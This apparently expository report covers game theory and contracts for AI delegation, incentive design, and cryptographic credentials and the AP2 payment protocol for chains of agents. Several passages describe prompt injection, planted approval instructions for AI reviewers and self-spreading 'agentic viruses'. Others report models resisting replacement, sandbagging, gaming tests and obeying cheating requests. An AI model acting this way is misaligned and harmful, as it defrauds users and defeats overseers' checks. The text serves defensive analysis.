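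In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to have an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1. This is a version of Chicken with a lower payoff than usual when neither side backs down.

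The countries change their instructions as follows:

1. Each tells its representative not to raise an army. The representative can still demand the desert by sending the country's leader.
2. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. But each representative must treat this outcome as if it were worth −3, like a war.
3. The instructions apply only if both countries give them. Otherwise a country that kept its army could invade the other and get 5.

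The representatives now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Only the consequences for the countries differ.

| Who demands the desert | Default payoffs | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, so neither needs to know how likely war was. The average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1 if each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and from 0 to 1 if each demands it half the time.

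Without the second step, the representatives would use the true payoff of 1 for a clash between leaders, and demanding would be their dominant action. Both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and received 2 would be worse off.

The argument assumes that representatives ignore strictly dominated options and play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption may not hold for language models, since the story around a game can affect how they play it, as mentioned in the last section. For example, a model might make bolder demands when a game is described as a clash between two leaders than when the same game is described as a clash between two armies, whatever its instructions.

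A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. In the extortion example, B could build its agent to treat the deletion of a worthless file as slightly worse than an attack on its website. A then does better by threatening the file. B's agent pays about as often as before, but if A carries out the threat, B loses only the file.

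### Programs that renegotiate

In the desert example, the countries have no beliefs about how their representatives will play. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the method to players who have such beliefs and submit programs that read each other. In their scheduling example from the section on conditional commitments, both assistants insisted on their own user's favourite slot, so the users never met.

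A renegotiation program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does, the first program works out what would happen if both followed their ordinary strategies. If the result is a clash and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise each follows its ordinary strategy. The two assistants could use this to replace a missed meeting, worth 0 to each user, with a meeting in slot 3, worth 1 to each.

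A player might fear that its willingness to renegotiate will encourage the other side to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming each player is certain that the other's program will treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat the ordinary strategy inside it, unless the two agree on an improvement. Under this assumption, renegotiating never makes a player worse off. They also assume that the players submit their programs independently and can read each other's code perfectly.

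The players may still disagree about which improvement to use. After a clash, A's user would prefer slot 1 and B's user slot 2, so renegotiation could lead to the same dispute again. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. This set can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance selects one of the shared outcomes.

Under somewhat stronger assumptions of the same kind, players have no reason to refuse an outcome that gives each side at least the lowest payoff it could get from an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. Here that lowest payoff is 1, so neither user does worse than if its assistant had given in completely. The method can't guarantee more. DiGiovanni has since written that the algorithm needs reworking, because offering this fallback unconditionally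 invites exploitation.

Agents may also demand more when they expect conflict to do less harm, much as insurance can make drivers less careful. Suppose an agent would normally demand 50 percent of a resource but demands 60 percent because it expects renegotiation to limit the harm from any conflict. If the other side turns out not to renegotiate, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. DiGiovanni leaves open exactly which limits on demands the other side should insist on before it agrees to take part.

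### Checking what a representative really wants

Safe Pareto improvements are also hard to verify. In the desert example, each country has to know that the other's representative really treats a harmless clash as if it were a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) objects that this requires a detailed view of how the representative makes decisions, which is unattainable when a person decides in their head. The paper proposes commitments that others can check afterwards from the players' actions.

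In one example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable sea passage. By default, each claims it either by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send their navies, each gets −10.

Instead, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers together. The countries have agreed beforehand which lottery over real actions each pair of papers selects. If *v* is a country's payoff in the original game, the lottery is supposed to give that country 0.6*v* + 2 on average. A payoff of 0 becomes 2, a payoff of 2 becomes 3.2, and 5 stays at 5. The extra value comes from sometimes letting one country control the whole passage, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other.

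For two navies, the formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve by tossing a coin to choose between joint control and war. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table gives −5.5, which doesn't fit their formula.) War is therefore still possible after a clash, but half as likely. Because every payoff changes by the same formula, the payoffs give the countries the same incentives as in the original dispute, so they should make the same choices.

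Anyone can check the lottery and whether the countries obeyed it, without knowing what either country privately wanted. But a country that draws a bad result still has reason to ignore it, so courts or the fear of a bad reputation would have to enforce the agreement.

### Harm to outsiders

A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the players whose payoffs are included in the game. The desert example doesn't include payoffs for anyone who already lives there, so the improvement could leave them worse off.

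Outsiders can benefit from the conflict that an agreement prevents. Suppose that without an agreement, two delivery firms would fight a price war that costs each firm 3 and saves their customers 10. If the firms' agents agree to divide up the districts by lottery instead, the firms save a total of 6 and the customers lose 10. Like a cartel, this agreement benefits both firms but leaves the firms and customers worse off by 4 overall.

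The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the public is sometimes better off when people can't make binding commitments. Two criminals are held in separate cells, and each can get a shorter sentence by testifying against the other. If they could bind themselves to stay silent, both would do better, but the police would lose their evidence.

A regulator could charge the parties for the harm they cause. If the delivery firms had to pay their customers 10, they would drop an agreement that saves them only 6. If the harm were 4, they could pay for it and still gain 2. Charging them requires someone to measure the harm, and the firms have no reason to help. Giving outsiders a vote avoids having to measure it, but if every customer has a veto, one customer can block an agreement that would benefit nearly everyone.

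### Lock-in and exit clauses

A commitment can also hurt the parties themselves if circumstances change. Suppose a job is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a supplier 4, and they agree on a price of 6. There is a 10 percent chance that the supplier's cost will rise to 30 before work starts. If the supplier can't withdraw, its average profit is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 24 = −0.6, so it won't sign.

An exit clause can save the deal. If the supplier can withdraw by paying the buyer 4, it withdraws only when its cost rises above 10, which is when the job is no longer worth doing. Its average profit is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. The buyer gains 4 whether the supplier does the job or pays the fee.

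A lower fee weakens the promise. If withdrawal costs only 1 and the supplier can serve one customer at a time, it will abandon the buyer for anyone who offers more than 7, even though the job is worth 10 to the buyer. The fee has to be high enough to cover the buyer's loss, which the supplier may not know.

An exit clause can make a threat worthless. In Chicken, suppose A commits to standing firm but can withdraw for a fee. If B also stands firm, A gets 0 by staying and 1 minus the fee by withdrawing. If the fee is below 1, A would withdraw, so B has no reason to yield. If the fee is above 1, A's commitment is credible, but A won't use the exit to avoid a crash. Low exit fees therefore discourage threats that would leave an agent worse off if it carried them out, which is often desirable.

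The parties could instead allow withdrawal only if both consent. This prevents either side from backing out alone, but it gives the side whose consent is needed bargaining power. When the supplier's cost rises to 30, the supplier would lose 24 by doing the job, while the buyer would gain only 4. The buyer can therefore demand up to 24 for its consent. In Chicken, mutual release would let two committed players avoid the crash, but players who expect to be released have less reason to hesitate before committing.

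Some commitments may also bind agents that don't yet exist. DiGiovanni warns that early AI systems or their developers could accidentally prevent later systems from using safe Pareto improvements. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid a system from changing its goals without human approval. If a conflict then cut the system off from all humans, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case. But the exception works only if nobody can fake or cause the loss of contact, and a system that wanted to change its goals might have reason to cause it.

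## Delegating a task to an agent whose work is hard to observe

An agent that delegates a task to another often sees only the result. If a translation contains a mistake, for example, the delegator can't easily tell whether the translator was careless or the text was difficult.

### Doing the task alone, using a known agent or hiring a stranger

A delegator has to find a worker, agree on terms and check the result. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs, and Oliver Williamson used them to explain why firms do some work with their own staff instead of buying it from others. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to an AI agent that can do a task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities are known, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with.

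Suppose an online shop's agent needs product pages in German. It can translate them itself for 0.20 per page, use a known sub-agent for 0.12, or hire a stranger on a market for 0.08. Instructing the sub-agent adds 2 to the total, while finding, contracting and checking the stranger adds 9.

| Total cost | 10 pages | 100 pages | 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it alone | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Known sub-agent | 3.2 | 14 | 122 |
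| Stranger on a market | 9.8 | 17 | 89 |

The agent should translate 10 pages itself, give 100 to the sub-agent and hire a stranger for 1,000. In practice, a larger job also takes longer to check, so the stranger's advantage would be smaller than in the table. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that agents should skip formal delegation for short, routine tasks with little at stake. A critical task may need so much monitoring that a human worker is cheaper than an AI agent.

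A small improvement in an AI system can lead a worker to stop checking its output, which lets more errors through. Suppose she can write a report herself at a cost of $10 or have the system write it for $1. A check costs $4 and finds every error, after which she redoes the report for $10. An error she misses costs $40. If the system is right 86 percent of the time, delegating costs $6.40 on average with checks and $6.60 without, so she checks. If it is right 88 percent of the time, delegating costs $6.20 with checks and $5.80 without, so she stops checking. The improvement therefore raises the share of her reports that contain errors from zero to 12 percent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that costly checking generally produces such abrupt switches between not delegating, delegating with checks and delegating without them.

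### From splitting the task to accepting the result

Tomašev and colleagues describe the stages a delegated task should go through, starting with decomposition, or splitting the task into parts. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if it can check the result precisely. If it can't, it splits the task further until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test.

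When a shop's 1,000 pages are translated into German, software can compare the prices and sizes with the originals and load each page to test its layout. But no automated test can show whether the pages are well translated. The agent still has to find out whether the German sounds natural, and splitting the pages into sentences doesn't make this easier to judge. For subjective work, Tomašev and colleagues expect that a person will usually have to say what is wanted and give several rounds of feedback.

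Following the rule can also push transaction costs above the value of the job. If an agent splits a job worth 20 into ten parts and each part adds 3 in overhead, the overhead comes to 30. Parts that pass their own checks may still not fit together, for instance if two translators use different German words for the same product.

In the next stage, assignment, agents bid for the parts much as they do under the Contract Net protocol, but language models can also ask questions and negotiate first. Tomašev and colleagues want the resulting contract to protect both sides. For example, the translator should be compensated if the shop cancels, and either side should be able to renegotiate if something unforeseen happens. The contract also specifies what the delegator may inspect, and whether the worker must follow exact instructions or may set its own sub-goals.

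Instructions can fail when the agent giving them is much more capable than the worker receiving them. The stronger agent may leave out things it wrongly assumes the worker knows, and a worker trained to follow instructions may not object. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to aviation and medicine, where junior staff sometimes stay silent about a senior colleague's mistake.

During the work, the delegator can monitor either the results or the process. Counting the finished pages in a shared folder is easy. Progress reports and the worker's written reasoning reveal more, but a worker from another firm may withhold these to protect its trade secrets, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

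The last stage is acceptance. The delegator can inspect the result itself, hire an auditor, or ask several agents for a verdict and pay those who agree with the majority. A majority verdict is less reliable if the judges are copies of one model. A dishonest worker can also plant instructions in its work that tell an AI reviewer to approve it. For some tasks, completion can be proved mathematically, as described two sections below.

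Human reviewers who receive too many requests for approval start approving work without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore reserve such requests for uncertain or important cases. They also suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do, so that those people stay skilled enough to judge an agent's work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose all of this but report no experiments. It is unclear how many real tasks an agent can split until every part is easy to check, or how often doing so would justify the overhead.

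### Paying for care that nobody can see

Suppose a job succeeds 60 percent of the time if the worker is careless and 90 percent of the time if it is careful. Being careful costs the worker 3, perhaps in extra computing, and being careless costs it nothing. The delegator sees whether the job succeeded but not whether the worker was careful. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

A fixed fee gives the worker no reason to spend the 3. If the delegator pays a fee *F* only on success, the worker takes care if

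0.9*F* − 3 ≥ 0.6*F*, which means *F* ≥ 10

With a fee of 10, the delegator pays 9 on average for care that costs the worker 3. The delegator can't keep any of the remaining 6, because a careless worker would also earn 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

The delegator will therefore sometimes forgo care that is worth more than it costs. If success is worth 20, care adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the expected value and costs only 3. But the delegator would have to pay 9 to get that care, so it does better by paying next to nothing for careless work. The delegator will pay for care only if success is worth more than 30.

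A check can reduce this loss. Suppose it catches a careless worker half the time and never accuses a careful one, and the delegator withholds the fee from any worker it catches. A careless worker then collects the fee 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of the time. Care is worthwhile if 0.9*F* − 3 ≥ 0.3*F*, so a fee of 5 is enough. Expected pay falls from 9 to 4.5, so the check is worth at most 4.5 to the delegator.

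In general, the lowest fee that makes care worthwhile is

*F* = *c* / (*p*₁ − (1 − *d*)*p*₀)

where *c* is the cost of care, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without it, and *d* is the chance that the check catches carelessness. A perfect check would lower expected pay to 3. The first half of that improvement in detection saves 4.5 and the second half only 1.5, so a cheap, imperfect check may be the better buy. False accusations raise the price again. If the half-effective check also failed 10 percent of careful workers, the fee would have to rise to about 5.88 and expected pay to about 4.76.

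*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI providers that secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer expects, which is hard to detect from the answers alone. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 and produces a result worth 2, while a bad one costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The customer can tell the results apart only by paying 1 for an inspection. After also paying 1 for the good model, the customer is left with nothing, even though the work itself creates a gain of 1.

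Saig and colleagues propose contracts in which the customer starts with a cheap check and uses its result to decide whether to pay for a detailed one. A customer buying bug fixes could run a few tests first, and the full set only if the early results made it worthwhile. In their experiments on question answering and programming, these contracts did better than contracts that couldn't adapt.

In theory, random inspections could cost almost nothing. The delegator could inspect one job in a hundred and pay a very large bonus if it passes, or inspect one in a thousand and pay an even larger bonus, and so on. But Saig and colleagues point out that a promise to inspect at a certain rate is hard to enforce. The delegator also has a reason to break it, since every inspection costs money and may trigger the bonus.

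### Whose incentive is it?

In these examples, the agent's owner or operator receives the fee and pays for the extra computing, so the hidden-effort calculation describes their incentive, not the language model's. They also decide which model to use, how long it may work and whether anyone reviews the output.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study this decision. The owner receives a share α of the value of the result and pays for the computing:

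profit = α × *q*(*x*) − *c* × *x*

Here *x* is the number of tokens, *c* is the cost per token, and *q*(*x*) is the accuracy, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The delegator sees only the accuracy. The owner gains by switching from a cheap model to a better one once its share is high enough.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models. In one pair, the larger model cost four times as much per token, and the theory predicted that the owner would switch to it for mathematics problems at a share of about 37 percent. The fitted curves imply that a delegator that settles for the smaller model should offer about 14 percent. It then receives correct answers to 43 percent of the problems and, after paying the owner's share, keeps value equal to 37 percentage points. If it offers just over 37 percent, it receives correct answers to about 70 percent and keeps 45 points,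 so it gains more from the larger offer.

A learning algorithm that played the owner and had to find the best choice by trial and error switched at 41 percent. A language model in the same role generally chose the right model but not the right number of tokens. The delegator was also a simple learning algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would set good terms for others.

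Many providers charge per token instead, which gives them a reason to let their models write long answers and reason longer than necessary about simple problems.

Some language models also respond to payoffs they only read about. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent can either do a small job worth 0.35 to itself or pay for a check that warns its partner of a hidden danger. The check secures a team prize worth 1, of which the agent gets a stated share. If the check costs 0.10, a purely self-interested agent pays for it only if its share is above 45 percent. The pair as a whole gains from the check whatever the agent's share.

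GPT-5.6 Sol followed the self-interested rule closely, never checking just below the threshold and always checking just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3 percent of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9 percent. Both had correctly answered questions about the payoffs, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss but put the partner's safety first.

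The setting also mattered. When both agents made their own decisions, Fable 5 checked 56 percent of the time if checks were free and 6 percent if they cost 0.15. A delegator therefore can't assume that a bonus described in the instructions will steer a model, or that a model that ignores its own payoff in one setting will ignore it in another.

### Can pay correct a model with the wrong goal?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the economics of delegation applies even when the workers are AI models with goals of their own. A supervising agent can't see everything its sub-agents know or do, and experiments have found models that pursue hidden goals such as avoiding replacement. Rauba and colleagues distinguish hidden actions, such as carelessness, from hidden information about what kind of agent the worker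 is. Monitoring and pay for results help with hidden actions, but hidden information requires the delegator to screen agents before hiring them.

Pay changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent values it. If a coding model has learned to avoid replacement, a bonus to its owner gives the model no incentive. A model trained with rewards for success may learn to appear successful, for example by writing code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. Screening can similarly fail if an agent behaves differently when tested. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which advanced models recognised that they were being tested or deliberately underperformed.

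Pay can still influence the owner who deploys the model. An owner who loses the fee when the model skips part of the work has a reason to test, supervise or replace it, regardless of the model's goals. This works only if the owner can find the problem and the possible loss is large enough. Risking a fee of 5 won't deter an owner from risking damage of 1,000 to someone else.

The model's developer benefits less directly from the fee. It earns more if its models win more work, so it has a reason to make them reliable. But if it trains them on which jobs customers accepted, it may teach them to pass the customers' checks instead of doing the work well.

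These two positions are compatible. Pay can work well when the owner saves money by being careless, for example by using a cheap model or too little computing. It helps much less when the model's goals are at fault and the owner doesn't know it.

### When several principals delegate

As the first section showed, agents can each serve their own principal well and still fail together. Sourbut and colleagues analyse this with what they call a delegation game. It consists of two games with the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and one with the principals'. A comparison of the two separates failures of control, where an agent doesn't serve its own principal, from failures of cooperation between agents. Either kind can result from the agents' preferences, which Sourbut and colleagues call alignment, or from their capabilities. The two self-driving cars from the first section could fail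 in all four ways:

| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | A car takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the beachfront | A car misjudges which route is better for its passenger |
| **Cooperation** | Each car wants the autobahn to itself | The cars can't plan or communicate well enough to avoid congestion |

Better pay for results might improve a car that misjudges routes, but it won't stop two loyal cars from crowding the same road.

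Sourbut and colleagues define a score from 0 to 1 for each of the four. If the agents are individually competent, their collective capability score measures how far they get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with an average payoff of 1.5, halfway between the equilibrium and the best outcome, score 0.5.

Sourbut and colleagues then generated random games with about ten outcomes each, held three of the four scores at 0.9 and varied the other. The principals did better when any score rose. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games.

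Agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals may still not produce the highest total value for them. Suppose cars A and B want the same charging slot, which is worth 10 to A's passenger and 2 to B's. Car A scores the slot as 1 and car B scores it as 2. Each car is perfectly aligned because it ranks the outcomes exactly as its passenger does. But if the cars cooperate to maximise their total score, B gets the slot and the passengers gain 2 instead of 10. The agents therefore also need a common scale. Bids in real money can provide one, but they favour richer users.

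It is also hard to tell from experience which kind of failure has occurred. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate from observed outcomes than capabilities. To estimate capabilities, they had to observe the agents acting both alone and together, because an agent that cooperates badly may still do well by itself. Observers may never see the outcomes that a more capable agent would have reached.

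### People who let their agents cheat

Some principals would rather have an agent cheat for them, whereas the hidden-effort problem assumes that the principal wants honest work. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most of which used a die-roll test of honesty. Participants privately saw 10 die rolls and were paid one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents, while one who always reported a six got 60.

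In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or gave the job to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule that told the machine what to report for each roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Share who chose honesty |
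|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a machine that followed an explicit rule | about 75% |
| By a machine that learned from examples | about 50% |
| By a machine with a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act, because this lets them avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The dial had seven positions, so someone who left it near the middle without much thought could have counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

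This complicates the advice to pay for results. A delegator that only offers to pay for high profits gives its agent much the same instruction as the dial. The agent may then act dishonestly without being explicitly asked to, whether or not the delegator wanted that.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for both a human and a machine. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. But the machines obeyed more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. Many human agents reported honestly, although they lost money by disobeying.

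Another experiment replaced the dice with earned income that people had to declare, with a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. The machines obeyed about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating. This time people did ask machines for slightly more cheating. They wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

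Warnings made the models more honest, but usually not completely. A general reminder about fairness did less than an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, and the ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's own message. Köbis and colleagues added the ban automatically, but a principal who wants to cheat would leave it out. A platform could insert it, but would need a separate ban for each kind of task. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

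Principals can also get dishonest work without giving instructions, by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty. In a supplementary study, people saw how agents had reported past die rolls and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A public record of agents' conduct can therefore help dishonest customers find a cheat, though it may also help honest customers avoid one.

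## Passing authority down a chain of agents

A worker that accepts a task may hand part of it to another agent, which may do the same. Each agent needs some authority, such as permission to spend the user's money. If that authority shrinks at every step, the last agent in the chain can do only limited damage, even if the user has never heard of that agent.

### One purchase and three agents

Suppose Nora asks agent A, her assistant, to arrange an evening at a concert. A asks agent B, which specialises in events, to get two tickets. B asks agent C to buy them from a particular box office.

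Nora and the agents each have a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check their signatures. A credential is a signed statement about its holder, here saying what an agent may do. Nora signs a credential for A, A signs one for B, and B signs one for C.

| Holder | Signer | Spending limit | Purpose | Expiry | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Nora | $300 | A concert evening | Friday, midnight | 2 |
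| **B** | A | $240 | Two tickets | Thursday, midnight | 1 |
| **C** | B | $200 | Two tickets from one box office | Thursday, 3 p.m. | 0 |

To buy the tickets, C signs an order and sends it to the box office with all three credentials. The box office's software follows the signatures back to Nora and checks the order against every limit in the chain. Each credential also contains its holder's public key, so a thief who copies C's credential can't use it without C's private key.

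The limits follow a rule that security researchers call attenuation: a delegate may pass on only part of the authority it holds, never more. Let *S*ᴀ, *S*ʙ and *S*ᴄ be the sets of purchases that the three credentials permit. C can make only the purchases that all three permit:

C's authority = *S*ᴀ ∩ *S*ʙ ∩ *S*ᴄ

This set can't contain anything outside *S*ᴀ. If B writes a $500 limit into C's credential, the box office still applies the lowest limit in the chain, which is then B's own $240.

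Attenuation doesn't limit total spending, however. B could give C and another agent separate credentials for $240 each. Each credential is within B's limit, but together the two agents could spend $480. To prevent this, someone who sees all the payments, such as Nora's card provider, has to keep a running total.

Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent that is good at buying tickets may be bad at judging other agents, so it might need an outside verifier's approval before it delegates. Agents could have standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. Agents would get access to something like a hospital's systems only for the length of one task, sometimes after a human approves.

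### Fixed tokens and live checks

Many websites already use OAuth, a standard that gives an app limited access to a user's account without the user's password. The user approves a list of permissions, and the app receives a token that proves the approval. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that OAuth suits agents badly. A chain of agents needs several nested tokens, and a token's contents can't change when circumstances do. An agent may also come up with an action that nobody thought to put on the list.

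Ibrahim and Li instead store each delegation as a link in a graph of users, agents and resources. When an agent tries to open a document, software checks whether a valid chain of links gives the agent access. Links can carry conditions. For example, an employee might let an agent read her email only while the agent runs inside the company's network.

A graph like this can reflect changes at once, but whoever checks a request needs access to the live graph, which is easy within one company. The box office, by contrast, can check Nora's chain of signatures without seeing any other company's internal records.

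Ibrahim and Li prove that their design enforces the rules correctly, and they test how much time its checks add on large artificial permission systems. These results can't show whether people will choose sensible rules or whether an agent will misuse access it legitimately has.

### Identity and revocation

A valid signature proves that the signer holds a certain private key, but not who the signer acts for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company. Certification would let someone vouch for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use, and withdraw the claim later. An agent ID would hold this information separately for each running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same model may work for different people.

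Identity binding needn't make names public. A trusted intermediary could hold Nora's name and release it only for legal action. The box office would learn just that a real person is behind A.

A key also doesn't prove which model an agent runs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone could build a good reputation with one model and then secretly switch to a malicious one. It proposes tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and to measurements of its behaviour. But harmless updates also change behaviour, so a strict test could raise false alarms, while a loose one could miss a model that misbehaves only rarely.

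Credentials also have to be revocable when something goes wrong. A signer can revoke one by listing it in a register that merchants check before accepting an order. If A revokes B's credential, C's credential stops working too, because C no longer has a valid chain back to Nora.

This works only if merchants check the register often. If the box office downloads it once a day, a stolen credential may work for up to 24 more hours. A credential that lasts an hour stops working within the hour, even if nobody notices the theft. But an agent that waits weeks for tickets to go on sale needs either a longer-lasting credential or repeated approvals.

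### How AP2 records the user's consent

Online payment systems usually assume that a person clicks "buy". In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which gives merchants and payment companies proof of the user's consent when an agent makes the purchase. According to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, Google was working with over 60 companies, including American Express, PayPal and Salesforce.

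AP2 uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving a specific one. At launch, AP2 used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition sneakers while the user is away:

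1. The agent drafts open mandates for these sneakers from one merchant, for at most $200 and within the next hour.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the user these limits. Once she approves them, for example with a fingerprint, it signs the mandates. The trusted surface can't use a language model, which might misreport what she is agreeing to.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs the details of the sale.
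4. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. They contain a hash of the merchant's offer, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this purchase. The merchant checks the checkout mandates.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

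If the user is present, she approves the final purchase herself, so the agent doesn't need open mandates.

The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies rather than to the merchant. This is useful because a merchant that knew the limit could raise its price to match. But a merchant that processes its own payments may see the limit anyway.

### Weaknesses in AP2

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. A hijacked agent might still buy the wrong thing within its limits, but it can't use a $200 mandate to buy a $2,000 watch.

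The protection against double spending is weaker. Suppose an open mandate lets an agent buy one pair of sneakers from any of three shops. A hijacked agent could sign a $199 purchase at each and spend $597. AP2's rules forbid this, but they don't require payment companies to reject the extra purchases, though the companies may do so. The user therefore depends partly on the shopping agent's software, which should keep the signing key away from the language model.

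In August 2026, the documentation was also confusing about units. It defined the maximum payment in cents, but one example gave it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another's read the number as dollars, the limit would become $20,000, a hundred times too high.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves handovers between shopping agents outside its scope, though its design could in principle support them. So a merchant has no standard way under AP2 to check a chain like Nora's. Nora would have to approve a mandate for C's key, or A would have to buy the tickets itself.

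### Competing standards

Version 0.2 of AP2 added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that develops standards for secure login. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is developing AP2 further. Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, its framework for recording what a user has approved.

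AP2 has several competitors. EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standard, is working on a way to share what a consumer has authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing rules for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). These announcements show interest, but not how many purchases agents make this way.

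PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on an effort to connect the different protocols. Translating between standards could introduce errors. For example, a user might allow only one purchase per month, but the merchant's standard might have no field for this limit. The only safe choice is for the translating software to reject the order, because otherwise it would have to drop the limit.

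### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to the folder where a company kept its billing records. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it has valid authority that someone else tricks it into misusing.

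Language-model agents are easy to confuse because they receive both instructions and data as text. Suppose B also lets C read Nora's email to look for discount codes, and the box office's web page contains a hidden instruction to forward her messages to a stranger. If C obeys, every signature is still valid. The attack would have failed if B had not given C access to her email. Ibrahim and Li therefore argue for building narrow permissions into the system instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack.

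Attenuation gives less protection against attacks that travel up the chain. A malicious C could hide an instruction in its report to B, and B might use its greater authority to obey it. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agentic viruses", planted instructions that also make an agent copy them to places where other agents will read them. B can reduce this risk by having ordinary code extract the price and seat numbers, so its language model never reads the rest of the report.

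### Instructions that lose their meaning

Suppose Nora tells A that she needs two seats together that her father can reach in a wheelchair. A asks B for "two accessible seats together". B asks C for "two seats together for under $200", and C buys two balcony seats at the top of a staircase. The purchase respects every limit in the credentials, because none of them requires wheelchair access.

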